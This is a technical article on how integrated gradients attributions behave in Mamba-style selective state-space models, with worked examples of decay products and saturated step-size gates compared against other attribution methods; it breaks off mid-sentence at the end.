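# Integrated gradients through long linear recurrences in state-space models

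## Integrated gradients and selective state-space models

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by dividing it among the inputs. For example, if a network computes a "positive" score for a film review, IG gives each word a signed share of that score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method for networks of any design in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and researchers still use it as a standard comparison for newer attribution methods.

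Selective state-space models are networks for long sequences. They read tokens (words, pieces of words, patches of an image) one after another and carry a memory of fixed size, the state, from each token to the next. At each token, the model shrinks the old state by a decay factor and adds a new term, computing both from the token itself. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed the best-known design, in *Mamba*, as a less computationally demanding alternative to the Transformer, whose attention layers compare every token with every other.

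IG works on Mamba unchanged because it requires only gradients, but the meaning of the resulting scores is less obvious. Inside a Mamba layer, a word near the start of a long text affects the layer's output at the end only through a product of hundreds or thousands of decay factors, each set by a later word. IG differentiates that product at many artificial inputs between a reference input and the real one. How the product changes across these inputs affects how much attribution the early word and the words in between receive.

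### The attribution method

Let F be the network's output as a function of an input vector x with coordinates x_1, …, x_n. IG requires a second input x′, the baseline, which stands for the absence of signal. For images the usual choice is a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient over the line, and multiplies the average by the distance that each coordinate has travelled:

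IG_i(x) = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give the one-line proof in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. By the chain rule, F changes along the path at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) · ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the IG_i. The proof requires gradients to exist along the path. They do not exist for max(x_1, x_2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where every point is a kink. Mamba's nonlinear functions are smooth, so this problem does not arise in Mamba.

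Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. The proof doesn't require a straight line, so any other smooth path between the same two points gives attributions with the same sum. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, F is the smaller of x_1 and x_2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG attributes the whole change of 1 to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller coordinate all along the line. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches coordinates from baseline to input one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each coordinate one half. Both methods satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove replacements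 from other sets of axioms. The straight line can therefore be justified, but the justification depends on which axioms one accepts.

In practice a computer replaces the integral by a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x_i′) · (1/m) · Σ_(k=1…m) ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network built from LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) because the function was so nonlinear. By completeness, the attributions should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so a mismatch means that m should be larger.

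For text, the coordinates are the entries of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors by which the network represents words. A single word may have hundreds of them, and nobody wants to read hundreds of scores per word. The natural remedy is to add them up:

IG(token t) = Σ_i (e_(t,i) − e_(t,i)′) · (average gradient for coordinate i of token t)

where e_t is the token's embedding and e_t′ its baseline. This is the inner product of the change in the embedding with the averaged gradient. The sum keeps completeness intact at the level of tokens, and it lets positive and negative coordinates cancel, so a token with a score near zero may still have large entries underneath. For the baseline in text models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. They concede that it corresponds to no valid input.

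Gradient × Input is a simpler alternative to IG. It multiplies each coordinate by the gradient at the real input, x_i · ∂F/∂x_i(x), with no path and no baseline. For a linear function without a constant term, it agrees with IG from a zero baseline. For other functions it can fail badly. The standard example is the one-variable function F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Gradient × Input gives x no credit for an output of 1. On the path from the baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so IG multiplies the average slope of one half by 2 and gets 1. The finite sum converges slowly to this value, giving 0.9 with 20 points and 0.99 with 200 if the slope at the kink counts as zero.

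Products cause the opposite error. If F = x_1 · x_2, Gradient × Input gives each factor the full product and so counts the output twice, while IG with a zero baseline gives each factor half. Mamba contains many such products. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) plotted the output score against the sum of Gradient × Input attributions for a 130-million-parameter Mamba trained on film reviews and for a Mamba-style image classifier. In both models, the sum disagreed severely with the score.

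### The recurrence and its surroundings

A Mamba layer has many channels, one for each coordinate of the vectors it works on, and runs a small recurrence in each channel separately. For one channel:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t u_t

y_t = C_t h_t

At position t, the channel receives the number u_t and outputs y_t. Its state h_t is a vector of N numbers that starts from zero. The matrix A is a learned constant. Gu and Dao make it diagonal and initialize its entries to negative values, −(n + 1) for the n-th entry, so that each decay factor lies between 0 and 1. The other coefficients, Δ_t, B_t and C_t, vary from token to token. To compute the positive step size Δ_t, the layer takes a linear projection of its input at position t, adds a learned offset, and applies softplus, log(1 + e^z). B_t and C_t are vectors of N numbers, also linear projections of that input. These coefficients depend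 on all the channels, so a token with u_t = 0 in one channel can still strongly affect that channel's state.

Earlier state-space models used the same coefficients at every position, so the weight of a past token depended only on how long ago it came. In the selective version, a large Δ_t erases the state and writes the current token strongly, while a small Δ_t leaves the state nearly unchanged and adds little of the token. B_t controls what enters the state, and C_t controls what is read out.

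The write coefficient Δ_t B_t is a simplification that Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) use in their analysis in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. Gu and Dao state the zero-order hold, which replaces Δ_t in each coordinate with (exp(Δ_t A) − 1)/A. The two hardly differ for small steps. With A = −1, the hold gives 0.095 for a step of 0.1. For a step of 3 it gives only 0.95, because the hold levels off (for A = −1 and B = 1 it is a sigmoid gate) while the simplified form grows without limit. At the initial step sizes that Gu and Dao choose, between 0.001 and 0.1, the choice of formula matters little for an entry of A equal to −1 and somewhat more for faster-decaying entries.

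A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks, each containing the recurrence, with residual connections that add each block's output to its input. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) describe the steps inside a block in *LATIM*. A normalisation layer rescales the token vectors, and a linear projection widens them to twice as many channels. A short causal convolution then mixes each position with the few before it, and the result passes through SiLU, a smooth activation function equal to z times the sigmoid of z. The output is u_t, from which the layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t. The recurrence, usually called the scan, runs next. A second projection of the rescaled token vectors, also passed through SiLU, gates the scan's output by multiplication, and a final projection returns the vectors to their original width.

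Within a block, only the convolution and the scan carry information between positions. The convolution reaches back just a few positions, so an early token can affect a much later position only through the scan.

### What one token does to the state

Unrolling the recurrence shows where each token's contribution sits. The first state is h_1 = Δ_1 B_1 u_1. The second is exp(Δ_2 A) Δ_1 B_1 u_1 + Δ_2 B_2 u_2, and by position T, where the rest of the network reads the state (the readout), there is one term for every token:

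h_T = Σ_(j=1…T) [exp(Δ_(j+1) A) · … · exp(Δ_T A)] Δ_j B_j u_j

Since A is diagonal, the N coordinates of the state never mix and each can be followed alone. Write −a for the entry of A that belongs to one coordinate. The bracket is then a product of ordinary exponentials with the same a, and their exponents add:

exp(−aΔ_(j+1)) · … · exp(−aΔ_T) = exp(−S_j), with S_j = a(Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_T)

S_j is the cumulative decay after token j, and exp(−S_j) is the retention factor, the share of token j's contribution to the state that remains at the readout. This share depends on the total decay rather than the number of steps, so three steps of size 1 erase as much as thirty steps of size 0.1.

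A token enters this formula in three places. It adds Δ_j B_j u_j to the state. Its step size also contributes to the cumulative decay of everything earlier tokens wrote. Finally, it shapes the readout at its own position through C_j. For the final output, only the last token's C_j matters, but in a stack of blocks the readout at every position matters, because later blocks take in all the outputs.

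The first two roles pull on the same number. Differentiate one coordinate of the final state with respect to the step size of a token k somewhere in the middle:

∂h_T/∂Δ_k = exp(−S_k) · [B_k u_k − a exp(−aΔ_k) h_(k−1)]

The first term in the bracket is the extra writing that a larger step brings, and the second is the extra erasure. The erasure term is proportional to the state just before the token. The same filler word therefore has a strong effect on the output just after something important, but no such effect at the very start of the text, where there is nothing to erase. IG assigns scores only to inputs, not to gates, so any effect that passes through a step size is included in the scores of the tokens that set it.

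### Freezing the coefficients

There is an easy way to get a tidy answer out of all this: run the model once on the real input, record every Δ_t, B_t and C_t, and from then on treat them as constants. The recurrence is then linear in the values u_t, and token j's contribution to the output of the channel at position T is

C_T exp(−S_j) Δ_j B_j u_j

summed over the N state coordinates. These contributions add up to y_T exactly. This is the frozen-coefficient decomposition. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, build an attribution method for video models on it, and it costs a single forward pass.

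Ali and colleagues arrange the same quantities in a table with a row for each output position and a column for each input position, and call the result hidden attention. It is fairly close to attention in a Transformer, with C_T acting as the query, Δ_j B_j as the key and u_j as the value. But there is no softmax to make each row sum to 1, and there is an additional retention factor that depends on every token between j and T. Each channel sums N such tables, and a small vision Mamba has 384 channels where the comparable Transformer has 3 attention heads, so Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba has roughly 100N times as many tables.

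Freezing the coefficients makes the scan a linear map, so Gradient × Input, IG from u = 0 and the table of hidden attention all give the same split. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues freeze the coefficients for this reason in their method, MambaLRP. They show that when Gradient × Input attributions fail to balance across the scan, the discrepancy comes entirely from gradient flowing through the coefficients, and freezing sets that gradient to zero.

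What freezing discards is the second and third roles. A two-token example makes the loss concrete. Take one channel with a single state coordinate, A = −1 and B = 1. The first token leaves the value 1 in the state. The second has u_2 = 0, so it writes nothing here, but its other channels set Δ_2 = 2 and C_2 = 3. The output is 3 · exp(−2) ≈ 0.41. The frozen decomposition gives all of it to the first token and nothing to the second. Yet a second token with a step size of 0.1, alike in every other respect, would have left the output at 2.71, and one with C_2 = 0 would have brought it to zero. (Even part of the first role drops out, since a token also chooses how strongly to write itself, and the frozen split takes that choice as given.)

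Making the coefficients depend on the input has a large effect. In the Selective Copying task, a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random distances among fillers. Gu and Dao report that a plain layer reaches 18.3% accuracy with constant coefficients and 97.0% with input-dependent ones. Inside the full Mamba block, accuracy rises from 56.4% to 99.8%. To solve the task, the model has to take small steps on the fillers. A frozen decomposition would presumably give the fillers scores close to zero, which accurately reflects how little they added to the state, but it would leave out that the early tokens survived because the fillers' steps were small.

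Here too, the sum is exact only over the values u_j that enter the scan, and each u_j already mixes several neighbouring tokens because the convolution comes first. Pitorro and Treviso point out that the SiLU after the convolution rules out an exact split over the original tokens, since the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. They approximate the split by applying SiLU to each piece separately, and the error vanishes only in a variant they retrained without the activation. Later blocks also transform the scan's output, so Trędowicz and colleagues claim exactness only for the state and give a first-order estimate for the logit, the raw class score used for prediction. IG differentiates the whole network, so its completeness holds for the logit itself, but each token's score then combines all three roles in one number.

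### Scoring an attribution

Since the two approaches can disagree about the same token, some outside test is necessary. The usual one removes inputs and watches the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues rank the features of an input by attribution and remove them step by step, recording the logit of the class that the model originally predicted. On images they mask pixels with zeros, a tenth of the picture at a time. They do this twice. When the most relevant features go first, a good ranking makes the logit collapse early and the area under the curve is small. When the least relevant go first, the logit should hold up for a long while and the area is large. The flipping score is the second area minus the first:

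flipping score = area (least relevant removed first) − area (most relevant removed first)

A higher score is better. A random ranking scores about zero because its two curves are the same on average, and a negative score means the ranking is worse than random. The score is in logits, so it can be used to compare methods on one model and one data set but is unreliable for comparisons across models.

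Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted tests of this kind from the start, arguing that a half-masked input is unlike anything in the training data and that the output may drop for that reason alone. Masking also doesn't stop a token from decaying the state, because softplus is positive everywhere and a token with a zeroed embedding still has a positive step size. It removes what the token wrote to the state and changes the step size, which may become larger or smaller. The flipping score therefore measures the combined effect of a token's write, its decay and its influence on the readout, relative to a replacement that also decays the state.

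## A worked example: one early token and a hundred decaying steps

This example applies IG to a long product of decay factors in a case small enough to solve exactly. It is an original calculation, not a published result. It reduces a Mamba layer to one channel with one state coordinate, A = −1, and a readout that returns the state unchanged. The first token writes the value v into the state. A hundred later tokens write nothing in this channel, but their step sizes add up to the cumulative decay S, so the output is v · exp(−S).

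At the baseline, the first token writes 0 and the later step sizes add up to S0. At the real input, the first token writes v and the later step sizes add up to S1. Each later token has a single input coordinate, which goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and its step size changes linearly with that coordinate. At a fraction α of the way along the path, the written value is therefore αv, and the decay and the output are

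S(α) = S0 + α(S1 − S0)

F(α) = αv · exp(−S(α))

The output at the baseline is zero, so by completeness the attributions must add up to v · exp(−S1).

### Dividing the output

The first token's coordinate is the value it writes. The gradient of the output with respect to that value is the retention factor exp(−S(α)), and IG averages it over the path:

IG(first token) = v ∫₀¹ exp(−S(α)) dα = v · (exp(−S0) − exp(−S1)) / (S1 − S0)

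The two retention factors are r0 = exp(−S0) and r1 = exp(−S1). Since S1 − S0 equals ln r0 − ln r1, the first token's attribution is v times (r0 − r1)/(ln r0 − ln r1), which is the logarithmic mean of r0 and r1. *New Estimates on Integral Inequalities and Their Applications* (2012) defines this mean as a when both numbers equal a, and places it between the geometric and arithmetic means. The geometric mean of r0 and r1 is the retention factor halfway along the path, so a single gradient taken at α = ½ would give the first token too little attribution.

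For the later tokens, a small increase in total decay lowers the output in proportion to its current size, so ∂F/∂S = −F. Together they get

IG(later tokens) = −(S1 − S0) · v ∫₀¹ α exp(−S(α)) dα

The factor −(S1 − S0) exp(−S(α)) is the derivative of exp(−S(α)) with respect to α. Integration by parts therefore turns the expression into

IG(later tokens) = v · exp(−S1) − v · (exp(−S0) − exp(−S1)) / (S1 − S0)

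The second term is the negative of the first token's attribution, so the two cancel in the sum and leave v · exp(−S1), as completeness requires.

Each later token's share of this total is proportional to the change in its own step size. If a hundred tokens change equally, each gets a hundredth, and if only one changes, it gets the whole total. Its position doesn't matter, because the state holds only the first token's value and a given amount of decay shrinks that value by the same factor whether it comes early or late. Tokens can also get credit when the total decay doesn't change. If one step size rises by d and another falls by d, so that S1 = S0, the token whose step size rises gets −½ · d · v · exp(−S0) and the other gets +½ · d · v · exp(−S0).

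### Erasing, keeping and fixed decay

Three choices of S0 and S1 show how much depends on the baseline.

Suppose first that the later tokens erase the first token's contribution. Their steps are 0.01 each at the baseline and 0.1 each at the real input, so S0 = 1 and S1 = 10. The output is 0.000045v, so almost nothing of the first token is left. Yet IG attributes 0.040870v to the first token, about 900 times the output, and −0.040825v to the later tokens together.

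The large scores arise partway along the path. The written value grows in proportion to α, while the decay starts weak and strengthens. The output climbs to 0.015v at α = 1/9, more than 300 times its final value, and then falls to almost zero. About 95% of the first token's credit comes from the first third of the path, where the later tokens still behave much as they do at the baseline. The two scores therefore reflect a large contribution and its erasure, neither of which is visible in the final output.

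If the numbers are reversed, so that S0 = 10 and S1 = 1, the later tokens take small steps at the real input and preserve what the baseline would have erased. The output is 0.368v. The logarithmic mean doesn't depend on the order of the two numbers, so the first token again gets 0.0409v, which is now 11% of the output. The other 89% goes to the later tokens because they preserved the first token's contribution, even though they wrote nothing themselves.

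IG splits the credit 11 to 89 between the first token and the later tokens, although the output nearly vanishes without either part. It is zero without the first token and 0.000045v with the baseline's step sizes. The Shapley–Shubik method, treating the later tokens as one player, would give each side about half. IG's split is uneven because the written value grows linearly along the path while the retention factor grows exponentially. At a point α on the path, the first token and the later tokens therefore share the rise in output in the ratio 1/α to 9. Most of the rise happens near the end, where this ratio is close to 1 to 9. With a thousand later tokens and the same individual step sizes, it would be close to 1 to 90, although the first token would be just as necessary. A low percentage for the first token here reflects the length of the text between it and the readout as much as anything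 about the token itself.

The last case has S0 = S1 = 10. This is a fixed recurrence, as in the earlier state-space models of the S4 family. The retention factor is constant along the path and the function is linear in the written value, so the choice of path doesn't affect the attributions. The first token gets 0.000045v, and the later tokens get zero.

### Other answers for the same output

Gradient × Input gives the first token v · exp(−S1) and the later tokens −(S1 − S0) · v · exp(−S1) together. The frozen-coefficient decomposition also gives the first token v · exp(−S1), which is the whole output, and the later tokens nothing. In units of v, with the first token's score before the slash and the later tokens' total after it, the methods compare as follows:

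| Setting | Output | IG | Gradient × Input | Frozen coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing (S0 = 1, S1 = 10) | 0.000045 | 0.0409 / −0.0408 | 0.000045 / −0.00041 | 0.000045 / 0 |
| Keeping (S0 = 10, S1 = 1) | 0.368 | 0.0409 / 0.327 | 0.368 / 3.31 | 0.368 / 0 |
| Fixed (S0 = S1 = 10) | 0.000045 | 0.000045 / 0 | 0.000045 / 0 | 0.000045 / 0 |

When the later tokens keep the value, the Gradient × Input scores add up to ten times the output. When they erase it, the sum is negative even though the output is positive (for positive v). The error equals the later tokens' term. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues remove that term by freezing, which gives the later tokens a score of zero whether they kept the early value or erased it.

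The disagreement can change a ranking. Suppose that, in the erasing case, the last of the hundred tokens also writes 0.01v, which reaches the readout undiminished. IG satisfies linearity, one of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues require, so an input's attribution for a sum of two functions is the sum of its attributions for each. The last token therefore gets 0.01v for its writing, less the 0.0004v that is its share of the erasure. The first token still has 0.0409v and ranks well above it. But the output is now 0.010045v, and the last token's writing supplies more than 99% of that. The frozen answer is therefore better here for finding out what the final state contains, while the IG scores describe how the output changed on the way from one particular baseline.

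Other complete methods also give different answers. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026, preprint) attributes the predictions of VMamba, an image classifier that runs a Mamba-style scan over a picture in four directions. Like IG, its method divides up the difference between the outputs at the input and at a reference. It passes credit backwards through the recurrence one step at a time instead of integrating, so it needs a decay factor for each step. In the erasing case, the first token would get 0.000045v with the real input's factors, 0.368v with the reference's, and 0.0045v with the midpoint of the two factors at each step, which is the choice Kakati and Puhan adopt. Each choice preserves the sum but leaves a different remainder for the later tokens.

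This comparison used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. All three rules conserved the difference in the logit, but their maps differed. The maps made with the input's factors had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the midpoint maps, while those made with the reference's factors had a correlation of only 0.54.

The negative scores in the erasing case may have a counterpart in the trained network. Within the scans of the smaller VMamba, Kakati and Puhan found positive credit for the values in all 14 blocks, but negative credit for the input-dependent coefficients in nine of them. Those coefficients include B_t and C_t as well as the step size, so the negative credit may not come from erasure.

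### How credit falls with distance

The same formula gives the credit of a token at any distance. Let n later tokens each contribute decay δ0 at the baseline and δ1 at the real input, so that S0 = nδ0 and S1 = nδ1. Then

IG(first token) = v · (exp(−nδ0) − exp(−nδ1)) / (n(δ1 − δ0))

For large n, the faster-decaying exponential becomes negligible. If δ is the smaller of the two rates, what remains is approximately

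IG(first token) ≈ v · exp(−nδ) / (n · |δ1 − δ0|)

So the credit falls exponentially at the slower of the two decay rates, and is further divided by the distance. The division comes from the path. The retention factor is near its highest value only on a stretch at one end, and the length of that stretch shrinks in proportion to 1/n. (A sum over a fixed number of points can then step over most of it, which is a source of numerical error on long sequences.)

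If the baseline doesn't decay at all, δ0 = 0 and the exponential disappears:

IG(first token) = v · (1 − exp(−nδ1)) / (nδ1) ≈ v / (nδ1)

The credit now falls only as one over the distance. With a decay of 0.1 per token at the real input, the first token's credit in units of v is:

| Later tokens | Share surviving at the real input | IG, baseline decay 0.01 per token | IG, baseline without decay |
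|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.597 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.0409 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.010 |

In the bottom row, a value that has decayed to almost zero still gets an attribution of 1% of v. The later tokens offset this with almost exactly −1%.

A Mamba step size is never exactly zero, so the 1/n law holds only approximately, when the baseline's steps are very small and the distance is moderate. With steps of 0.001, the smallest that Gu and Dao use at initialization, the first token gets 0.091v after a hundred later tokens, close to the 0.100v it would get without decay. Ali and colleagues' simplified analysis replaces softplus with ReLU, which is zero for negative numbers, so a step there can be exactly zero.

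When the real input has the slower decay, the same law makes the first token's share of the output fall as 1/(n(δ0 − δ1)), because the output also falls as exp(−nδ1) and the exponential cancels. The more steps a token's value travels with little decay, the more of the credit goes to the tokens it passes.

### Do distant contributions vanish?

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a single layer with a diagonal recurrence whose decay factors all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Under mild smoothness conditions, they prove that the derivative of the output at position t with respect to the input at an earlier position s is at most of order exp(−κ(t − s)), where κ is proportional to log(1/A_max) and A_max is the layer's largest decay factor. They also plot the logarithm of this derivative against distance for Mamba models of several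 sizes and find a straight downward line both at initialization and during training.

The theorem applies to the gradient at one input, whereas IG averages gradients over many inputs. To bound the IG score, A_max has to be the largest decay factor anywhere on the path, including the baseline. In the erasing case, this is the baseline's exp(−0.01), about 0.990, while the real input's factor is exp(−0.1), about 0.905. The credit still eventually vanishes exponentially, but at a rate set by the baseline, which is an artificial input. If the baseline has no decay, A_max is 1 and κ is zero, so the bound no longer implies any decline.

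Wang and colleagues' observations of trained models are compatible with large IG scores for early tokens. In one test, they classified CIFAR-10 images as sequences of 1,024 pixels and read the prediction from an extra token at the end. Noise on the last 32 pixels cut a Mamba model's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise on the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. A Transformer showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling from 58.0% to 53.5% when the noise was at the end and to 44.7% when it was at the beginning. These results are good evidence that this Mamba model made little use of the first pixels, but they don't limit the size of those pixels' IG scores, which could be large if later pixels had scores of the opposite sign.

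A distant token's IG score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has retained that token. The score is 0.0409v both in the erasing case, where changing the first token hardly moves the output, and in the keeping case, where the whole output depends on that token.

### What real models change

The exact numbers depend on the cumulative decay S(α) changing linearly with α. In a Mamba model, the embeddings change linearly along the path, but the step sizes are nonlinear functions of them, so S(α) is curved, and it can be far from linear when the path starts from a zero embedding. If the first token's written value grows linearly, its credit is still v times the average of exp(−S(α)). That average lies between the lowest and highest retention factors on the path, but it is no longer their logarithmic mean.

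Assuming that the written value grows linearly with α is also a simplification, because Mamba writes Δ_j B_j u_j, and both B_j and u_j depend on the token. If both grow in proportion to α while Δ_j stays constant, the written value grows as α²v and is still small where the decay is lowest. The first token's credit in the erasing case then drops from 0.0409v to 0.0091v, and with a baseline that doesn't decay, it falls as the inverse square of the distance. The qualitative result still holds, since 0.0091v is 200 times the output, but the exponent in the distance law depends on how the written value grows with α.

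A real layer also has many channels, and in the original Mamba each channel has several state coordinates that decay at different rates. If a second coordinate had A = −2 and received the same value v, the first token would get 0.0075v through it in the erasing case, compared with 0.0409v through the coordinate with A = −1. Distant tokens therefore get most of their credit through slowly decaying coordinates, unless C_t gives those coordinates little weight. The differences between versions of Mamba matter here, as *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains. Mamba-2 uses one decay rate for all the coordinates in a head (a group of channels), so a single S describes them all. Mamba-3 adds a rotation by an angle that depends on the input, so an early token's contribution can change sign along the path, and the positive and negative stretches cancel in the average.

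Selection in trained models may also rely less on the step size than the example suggests. In *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, Bhattacharya (2026) measured which state coordinates carry the signal in Mamba models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, in the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and in Mamba-2. The coordinates in use changed with the context. By holding individual signals fixed, Bhattacharya attributed most of the change to B_t and almost none to the step size. These results concern where in the state a model stores information, not how long a token's value survives there. Still, they give reason to expect that a good part of the credit passing through the coefficients belongs to how the model writes to its state, which the example leaves out.

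Finally, the example has only one layer. In a model with several, one layer can carry an early token's value a few hundred positions, and the next can read it from the output there and carry it further. Wang and colleagues found that deeper models make better use of long contexts, up to a point where more layers stop helping. Each such path through the layers has its own product of decay factors, and IG adds up the gradients through all of them, so no single S describes the distance between a token and the logit.

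## A worked example: a step-size gate that has saturated

In the hundred-step example, the step sizes changed linearly along the path. In a Mamba layer, a softplus produces each step size, and the softplus and the exponential together form a gate that is flat at both ends. A gate is saturated when it is on a flat stretch, where its gradient is close to zero even if it has just erased the whole state. The examples below, with one such gate and then two in a row, are again original calculations.

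### From softplus to a sigmoid gate

Let z be the number that goes into the softplus, so that Δ = log(1 + e^z). For a state coordinate with A = −1, the decay factor is

exp(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^z) = 1 − σ(z)

where σ is the sigmoid function. This agrees with a theorem that Gu and Dao prove for a state with one coordinate, A = −1, B = 1 and the zero-order hold. The recurrence then takes the form

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t u_t, with g_t = σ(z_t)

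which is the gating of older recurrent networks. When z is very negative, g_t is close to 0, which suits a filler such as "um". When z is large, g_t is close to 1, which clears the state at the boundary between two unrelated documents in one sequence.

The slope of the decay factor with respect to z is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). It is −0.25 at z = 0 and about −0.0025 at z = ±6. Beyond these points, its magnitude shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of z. The gradient therefore almost vanishes both for tokens that the layer ignores and for tokens that wipe the state.

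The step size itself is flat only at the lower end, because softplus(z) is close to z when z is large. According to Kakati and Puhan, VMamba adds the simplified term Δ_t B_t u_t to the state. A token that has completely erased the past can therefore still have a sizeable gradient through this term. In the examples below, the gated tokens add nothing to the state.

For another entry A = −a, the decay factor is (1 + e^z)^(−a) and its slope is −a · σ(z) · (1 + e^z)^(−a). The slope still vanishes at both ends, but the steepest point moves to z = −ln a. With A = −16, that point is at about z = −2.8, and the gate already loses 4% of the state at z = −6. With A = −0.1, the gate retains 55% of the state at z = 6 and doesn't get down to 0.25% until z = 60. A channel has one z but several state coordinates, so the same token can saturate the fast coordinates while the slow ones are partway through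 the transition.

### One gate

Suppose an early token has left the value 1 in a coordinate with A = −1, and the gate's z at one later token rises from −6 at the baseline to 6 at the real input. At the baseline, the step size is 0.0025, within the range Gu and Dao use at initialization. Retention falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995.

The gradient at the real input is −0.00247. Multiplying it by the change of 12 in z gives −0.030, about 3% of the true change. IG instead multiplies the average gradient over the path, −0.0829, by 12, which gives −0.995. This equals the whole change because completeness requires the attributions to sum to it, and z is the only input. About 77% of the attribution comes from the middle third of the path, where z lies between −2 and 2. If z is a linear projection of many input coordinates, IG divides the attribution among them in proportion to how much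 each one changes z.

Recovering the change between baseline and input is useful only if the gate's state differs between the two. If z moves from 6 to 12, the gate erases nearly everything at both points, and IG gives z a score of −0.0025. The same happens at the lower end. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for language models, notes that for softplus at very negative z, the whole path can lie in a region of tiny gradients, so IG comes out near zero. These scores correctly describe the difference between the two points, but they don't show whether the gate is open or closed.

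### Two gates that erase the same value

Now let two later tokens act on the same value, which stays at 1 along the whole path. The output is the product of their decay factors:

F = (1 − σ(z_1)) · (1 − σ(z_2))

If both gates move from −6 to 6, the output falls from 0.995 to 0.000006. The output depends on both gates in the same way, so IG attributes half of the change, −0.4975, to each.

If the second gate's z goes from −6 to 30 instead, the output at the real input is practically unchanged, since almost nothing was left to erase. But each z changes at a constant rate along a straight path, and the second gate's z now changes three times as fast. It passes 0 a sixth of the way along the path, while the first gate's z reaches 0 only at the halfway point, after the second gate has already erased the value. IG attributes −0.976 to the second gate, about 98% of the total, and −0.019 to the first.

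| Second gate ends at | It passes z = 0 at | Second gate's share of IG | Output if only the second gate returns to −6 | Output if only the first gate returns to −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | α = 1/2 | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 12 | α = 1/3 | 83% | 0.0025 | 0.000006 |
| 30 | α = 1/6 | 98% | 0.0025 | 10⁻¹³ |

In every row, returning one gate to its baseline restores at most 0.0025 of the value, because the other gate still erases it. Returning both restores 0.995. The value would therefore still be erased without a gate that receives 98% of the attribution. The order of the two tokens doesn't affect this, because the output is a plain product.

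The size of the score can't distinguish redundant gates from jointly necessary ones. If both gates move from 6 down to −6, so that the baseline erases the value and the real input keeps it, IG follows the same path in reverse and gives each gate +0.4975. Returning either gate to its baseline then cuts the output from 0.995 to 0.0025. The scores are the same size as in the erasing case, but changing one gate has about 400 times the effect. Kakati and Puhan give a similar warning about their own method, which accounts exactly for the difference in the logit but does not estimate the effects of interventions. Finding redundant erasure requires changing gates together, or at least intervening on them directly, as the gate transplants in VideoMamba do.

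The Shapley–Shubik method gives each gate almost exactly half the credit in all three rows. This seems the better description of two gates that are each sufficient alone, but it doesn't show that either one is dispensable. *IG2* (2024) contains a sharper example of the problem, in which the output is the maximum of two features and the straight path gives no credit to the smaller one.

### Gradients from the flat parts of the path

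Saturation was the original argument for IG. Sundararajan and colleagues require a feature to get a nonzero attribution if the baseline and the input differ only in that feature and give different outputs. They used 1 − max(0, 1 − x) as an example of a function whose gradient breaks this rule. A smooth gate never quite breaks the rule, since −0.030 isn't zero, but the error is almost as bad.

Later work found that IG also collects a great deal of attribution from the flat part of its path. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the point where the output has made 90% of its change. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs, Inception-v3 reached that point after 28% of the path on average. By completeness, the attributions from the remaining 72% add up to only a tenth of the total sum, but their norm was about 2.5 times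 that of the attributions from the first part. The average ratio was about 1.8 for two other convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Keeping only the first part, a variant the paper calls Left IG, raised Inception-v3's result on a pixel-removal score, close in design to the flipping score, from 0.249 to 0.284. The second part alone scored 0.157.

On a stretch of the integration path where the output hardly changes, large attributions are possible only if they cancel. They can't cancel when two gates both close, because every contribution is negative, so each must be small for the total to stay near zero. Cancellation requires inputs that change the output in opposite directions, for instance one step size that rises while another falls by the same amount. A long text with many gates has many opportunities for this, but how much cancellation occurs in trained Mamba models is an empirical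 question.

Left IG doesn't help with redundant erasure either. In the example where the second gate ends at 30, cutting the path at 90% leaves that gate's share at 98%, because the imbalance arises before the output becomes flat.

A different remedy weights the path instead of cutting it. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply each gradient by the slope of the output along the path, so that flat stretches count for little:

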